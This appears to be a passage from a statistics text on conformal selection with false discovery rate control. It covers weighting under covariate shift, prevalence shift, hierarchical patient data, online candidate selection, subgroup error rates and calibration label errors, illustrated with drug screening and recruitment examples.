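Family B makes up 10% of the calibration set and 50% of the candidates, so its weight is 5. The weight of A is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Only the ratio matters, so the weights can be 9 for B and 1 for A. The ten bad calibration cases above the cut-off then have a total weight of $4 \times 1 + 6 \times 9 = 58$ out of 1,800, or 3.2%, which correctly predicts 32 false discoveries among 1,000 candidates. A candidate from B at the cut-off has a weighted p-value of 67/1809, or 0.037, compared with 0.011 without weights.

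If a laboratory selected each molecule for labelling with known probability $\pi(x)$, the weights are proportional to $1/\pi(x)$ when the candidates represent the whole library, and to $(1-\pi(x))/\pi(x)$ when the candidates are the molecules it left unlabelled.

### Why plain Benjamini-Hochberg is not enough

The proof for cfBH relies on positive dependence among the p-values, which unequal weights can remove. If the calibration set happens to contain less weight in one place, this can make one p-value smaller and others larger.

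Jin and Candès proved that if the weights are bounded, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still controls the FDR in the limit of a large calibration set. The FDR stayed within the target in all their experiments, but they left open whether the rule controls it in every finite sample.

Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proved that the FDR can exceed the target. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration cases, 8 candidates and a target of 10%, the FDR is 11.36%. The largest weight in this example is 137 times the smallest. Several good candidates share a p-value, so the rule admits or rejects them together. It tends to admit them when the calibration set also makes the bad candidates look good, and the longer list then lets in more bad candidates.

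The excess is usually small when the calibration set is large. Let $B$ be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In the worst cases that Lim could find with $B$ at most a tenth of $n$, the FDR exceeded the target by at most a fraction

$$0.17\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{n\alpha}}$$

of the target. With 5,000 calibration cases, 100 candidates, a weight ratio of 9 and a target of 10%, this gives an FDR of at most 12.3%. The formula is a rule of thumb from a numerical search. Lim also proved a bound that lets a user restore the guarantee by running the rule at a lower level, but the bound is much looser. For 100 candidates and a target of 10%, it limits the excess to 30% of the target only if $n$ is at least about 38,000 times $B$.

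Jin and Candès's procedure, weighted conformalized selection, has an exact guarantee when the weights are correct. It follows the steps of OptCS, but with a single model and weighted p-values. It adds each candidate $j$ in turn to the calibration set, with that candidate's own weight, and computes the other candidates' p-values against this enlarged set. Those p-values determine the limit that candidate $j$ must meet. A pruning step then produces the final list.

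The proof pools the calibration cases with a bad candidate $j$ and conditions on the pooled set, but not on which member is the candidate. Each member is the candidate with probability proportional to its weight. Given the pooled set, the p-value of $j$, computed with its true outcome, is independent of the other candidates' p-values computed against the pooled set. The proof uses this independence in place of the missing positive dependence.

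The strictest pruning, which uses no random numbers, can discard every candidate. In simulations with 250 calibration cases and 100 candidates, it never selected any. Jin and Candès recommend randomised pruning, as in OptCS. With large calibration sets, randomised pruning gives almost the same list as plain Benjamini-Hochberg. On a bank-marketing dataset, the two procedures disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 candidates.

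### Known and estimated weights

To test the method with known weights, Jin and Candès returned to the HIV data. They trained a neural network on 40% of the molecules, then chose calibration molecules from the rest with a probability that rose with the predicted activity. This imitates a laboratory that tests the most promising molecules first. Over 200 runs, the FDR stayed within targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from noise. The same was true for 5,000 drug-target pairs, where the clipped score again had much higher power than the residual score.

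The weights are usually unknown. A common way to estimate them is to train a classifier to separate new candidates from labelled cases and use its predicted odds. The theory requires separate data for this step, so a laboratory has to set aside some labelled molecules and some from the new library, which don't need labels. If $\hat\gamma$ is the largest factor by which any estimated weight is wrong in either direction, the FDR is at most about $\alpha$ times the average of $\hat\gamma^2$. At a target of 10%, this bound is about 14.4% if the weights are wrong by up to a factor of 1.2, and 22.5% if they are wrong by up to a factor of 1.5. The actual FDR may be much lower.

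*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on testing whether a batch of generated designs contains a success, suggests three checks on estimated weights:

- After weighting, the average of any feature in the calibration data should be close to its average among the candidates.
- The user can create an artificial shift in labelled data, for example by putting different molecular scaffolds in the calibration and test sets, and use the known outcomes to check the p-values.
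- The user can vary the weights within a plausible range and see how much the results change.

### When a few cases carry most of the weight

Weighting reduces power because it makes the smallest possible p-value larger for candidates of a rare type. In the two-family example, a candidate from B that outscores every bad calibration case has a p-value of 9/1809, or about 0.005, the same as it would have with an unweighted calibration set of 200 cases. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg rule at a target of 10%, any list that includes a candidate from B must therefore have at least 50 members, compared with 10 without weights. A list with only candidates from A needs six, so lists shorter than 50 exclude B, the family that the laboratory had rarely tested.

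If the calibration set had only one molecule from B, that molecule would carry half of the total weight. No candidate from B could have a p-value below one third, so none could be selected at a target level below one third. If the calibration molecule from B were bad and had a high score, every candidate from A that scored below it would have a p-value above one half. If the calibration set had no molecules from B, weighting could not correct the shift.

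Random tie-breaking removes these hard limits, but which candidates from B get small p-values then depends largely on chance. Qin and colleagues also expect weighted conformal selection to have low power. They adapt their own rule, which does not use p-values, to covariate shift. The most direct remedy is to label more molecules of the rare type. The user should check the distribution of the weights before the screen, since this requires no outcomes.

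### A different share of bad candidates

Historical data often contain too many successes, because laboratories do not keep every failure. Even if bad candidates score exactly as bad calibration cases do, a higher null share in the new pool can then break the guarantee for the clipped score. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* shows that the worst-case FDR in large samples is

$$r \min\left\{1, \frac{\alpha}{p}\right\},$$

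where $p$ is the null share in the calibration population and $r$ is the null share in the new one. With $p = 20\%$, $r = 80\%$ and a target of 10%, the FDR can approach 40%. There is no inflation if bad cases are at least as common in the calibration population as in the new one.

Ranking candidates only against the bad calibration cases restores the guarantee, because the share of bad cases in the calibration data no longer matters. This also works if a laboratory deleted some of its inactive molecules, as long as the deletions did not depend on the molecules' features.

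However, the method depends heavily on the highest scores among bad cases. The paper's constructed example has 999 bad calibration cases and 2,000 candidates, 80% of them bad, and the model ranks every good candidate last. If just 1.5% of the bad candidates come from a new type that outscores the whole calibration set, the FDR is at least 82%, against a target of 10%. These candidates can fill a list on their own, because a non-empty list needs only 20 members and about 24 of the new type are expected.

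The most reliable fix is for the laboratory to label a random sample of the new population before the screen and use this pilot as its calibration set. However, a pilot of only 100 molecules greatly reduces power. With 1,000 further candidates and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the screen must select at least 100 candidates or none. If 80 of the pilot molecules are bad and the laboratory adds 199 bad molecules from its old data, the minimum falls to 29. Pooling is safe only if the old and new bad molecules have the same distribution of scores. The paper gives a correction for when the distributions differ, but the corrected method never selects a candidate that the pilot alone would have excluded.

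### Several measurements per patient

A dataset with ten visits from each of 200 patients has 2,000 rows, but far less information than 2,000 unrelated cases. If the model misjudges one patient, it may wrongly give high scores to all ten of that patient's visits. A test on old data should keep each patient's visits in the same set, as it should copies of a molecule.

Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, replace exchangeability with a weaker condition. Patients must be exchangeable with one another, and so must the visits within each patient. If the user draws one visit at random from each of $K$ calibration patients, a new visit can be ranked against these $K$ visits to give a valid p-value. But candidate visits from the same patient depend on each other, and Lee and Ren give a counterexample in which this dependence causes the Benjamini-Hochberg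 rule to exceed the target FDR by a wide margin.

Their method uses e-values instead, since e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence. For each new patient, it finds a score cut-off from the drawn calibration visits and the candidates of all *other* new patients. Leaving out the patient's own visits keeps the cut-off from depending on the candidate being tested. A visit below the cut-off gets an e-value of zero, and a visit above it gets

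$$E = \frac{K+1}{1 + \text{number of drawn bad visits above the cut-off}}.$$

With 200 calibration patients and three such bad visits, the e-value is 201/4, or about 50. For 1,000 candidate visits and a target of 10%, e-BH can select visits only if at least 200 have e-values this large.

The e-value cannot exceed $K+1$, where $K$ is the number of groups. When each patient is a group, the number of patients therefore limits power, however many visits each one has. In one application, Lee and Ren calibrated on patients from 20 health centres, treating each centre as a group. At a false discovery rate target of 10%, a non-empty list must then include at least 48% of the candidates, unless the user adds a randomised boost.

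A different draw of visits can give a different shortlist. A second version of the method avoids this by using every visit and weighting each by one divided by the patient's number of visits. In simulations with 200 calibration groups, both versions controlled the FDR, but the second had lower power. The version with random draws performed almost exactly like Benjamini-Hochberg on the corresponding p-values, so the guarantee barely reduced performance in these simulations.

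### Candidates that arrive one at a time

Recruiters often receive applications over several weeks and cannot withdraw an invitation once sent. Rerunning cfBH after each application can drop an applicant who has already been invited. With a target of 10%, cfBH selects a first applicant whose p-value is 0.1. If the second applicant's p-value is 0.2, rerunning cfBH on both selects neither. In a simulation with 500 candidates, Liu, Xi and colleagues found that rerunning cfBH reversed between 5 and 14 selections on average, depending on the model (*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*).

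Their method, OCS-ARC, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, makes every selection final but lets a rejected candidate be selected later. Before the first candidate arrives, the user fixes a series of positive numbers $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ that add up to at most 1. At time $t$, the procedure finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ of the candidates so far satisfy

$$p_j \le \alpha k \gamma_j,$$

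and selects those candidates. The limit for a given candidate depends on later arrivals only through $k$, which can never fall, so a selected candidate stays selected.

In the experiments, $\gamma_1$ is 0.01 and each later value is 1% smaller than the one before. With a target of 10%, a first candidate with a p-value of 0.0015 exceeds the initial limit of 0.001 and is not selected. A second candidate with a p-value of 0.0012 would also fail on its own. With $k = 2$, the limits rise to 0.0020 and 0.00198, so the procedure now selects both.

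The FDR is at most $\alpha$ at every fixed time if the calibration cases and candidates are independent draws from one population. This guarantee does not automatically cover a recruiter who stops as soon as all positions are filled, because the stopping time depends on the results. Liu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee fails if the population changes over time.

In simulations and on recruitment data, OCS-ARC had clearly higher power than an online Bonferroni rule, which selects a candidate only if $p_t \le \alpha\gamma_t$. That rule is a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show how much power the user loses by making selections final. The loss can be large for late arrivals. The 500th candidate's $\gamma$ is about 150 times smaller than the first one's, and even with 50 selections, its limit is only 0.00033. With 1,000 calibration cases, a candidate that outscores all of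 them can meet this limit only if the random number used in its p-value happens to be favorable. A more slowly falling series raises the limits for late candidates but reduces power at the start.

### Error rates within subgroups

The FDR can be on target overall but much too high within a group. In the two-family example, before the mix changed, the list had 80 molecules from A, 4 of them bad, and 20 from B, 6 of them bad. The error rate was 10% overall, but 5% in A and 30% in B. If A and B were two groups of patients, people in B would receive far less reliable selections. The user can see this problem only by reporting the realised FDR for each group.

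The simplest fix is to run cfBH separately in each group, with calibration cases from the same group. This controls the FDR in each group, but small groups lose power. With 100 calibration cases and 100 candidates from B, any non-empty list at a 10% FDR target must contain at least 10 candidates, all from B. If B never has more than eight good candidates, at least 20% of every non-empty list is false. To keep the FDR within 10%, the procedure must then return an empty list at least half the time. Salem and colleagues' separate cut-offs for language-model answers had a similar drawback.

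Controlling the FDR separately in each group also doesn't guarantee the FDR of the combined list. If two independent groups contain only bad candidates and each has a 10% chance of a non-empty list, the combined list has a 19% chance of being non-empty, and therefore an FDR of 19%. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of groups restores the overall guarantee but reduces power further. When all the lists are long and their FDPs vary little, the combined rate will usually be close to the target without this correction.

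When small groups have only a handful of calibration cases each, it is often better to merge those that the model treats alike, or to label more cases from them, than to calibrate on so few. The user has to choose the groups before looking at the calibration outcomes. Lee and Ren list FDR control given a group's features as an open question for hierarchical data.

### Problems that only new labels reveal

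Weights depend on features, so they cannot correct for a change in how those features relate to outcomes. Suppose a virus mutates and one in five formerly active molecules no longer binds to it. A shortlist that would have been 10% false is now 28% false. The molecules, their features and their scores are the same as before, so every weight is 1 and no classifier can tell old candidates from new ones. Jin and Candès describe how to test new cases for such a change, but the test needs the outcomes of those cases. The same problem arises if chemists chose the labelled molecules for reasons not reflected in the recorded features.

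Wrong calibration labels are equally hard to detect. If 30% of the high-scoring bad calibration cases are mislabeled as good, the clipped score leaves them out and the estimated FDP is only 70% of the true one. A target of 10% then gives a real FDR of about 14%. Mislabeling good cases as bad reduces power. If 5% of the high-scoring good cases are mislabeled this way, the estimated FDP cannot fall much below 5% even for a perfect list, and a target of 10% gives a real FDR of about 5%.

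A test on old data would show the FDR on target in both cases, because the mock candidates have the same label errors as the calibration set. To find such errors, the laboratory has to remeasure some examples with a more accurate method. To detect a changed relation between features and outcomes, it has to label new candidates, for example by auditing a shortlist.

A random pilot can repair the problem that an audit only detects, because the pilot's labels reflect the current relation between features and outcomes. The laboratory should fix the size of the pilot in advance, draw it from the whole new population rather than from the top of the ranking, and exclude its members from the candidate pool. Retraining the model on new labels requires a separate sample.
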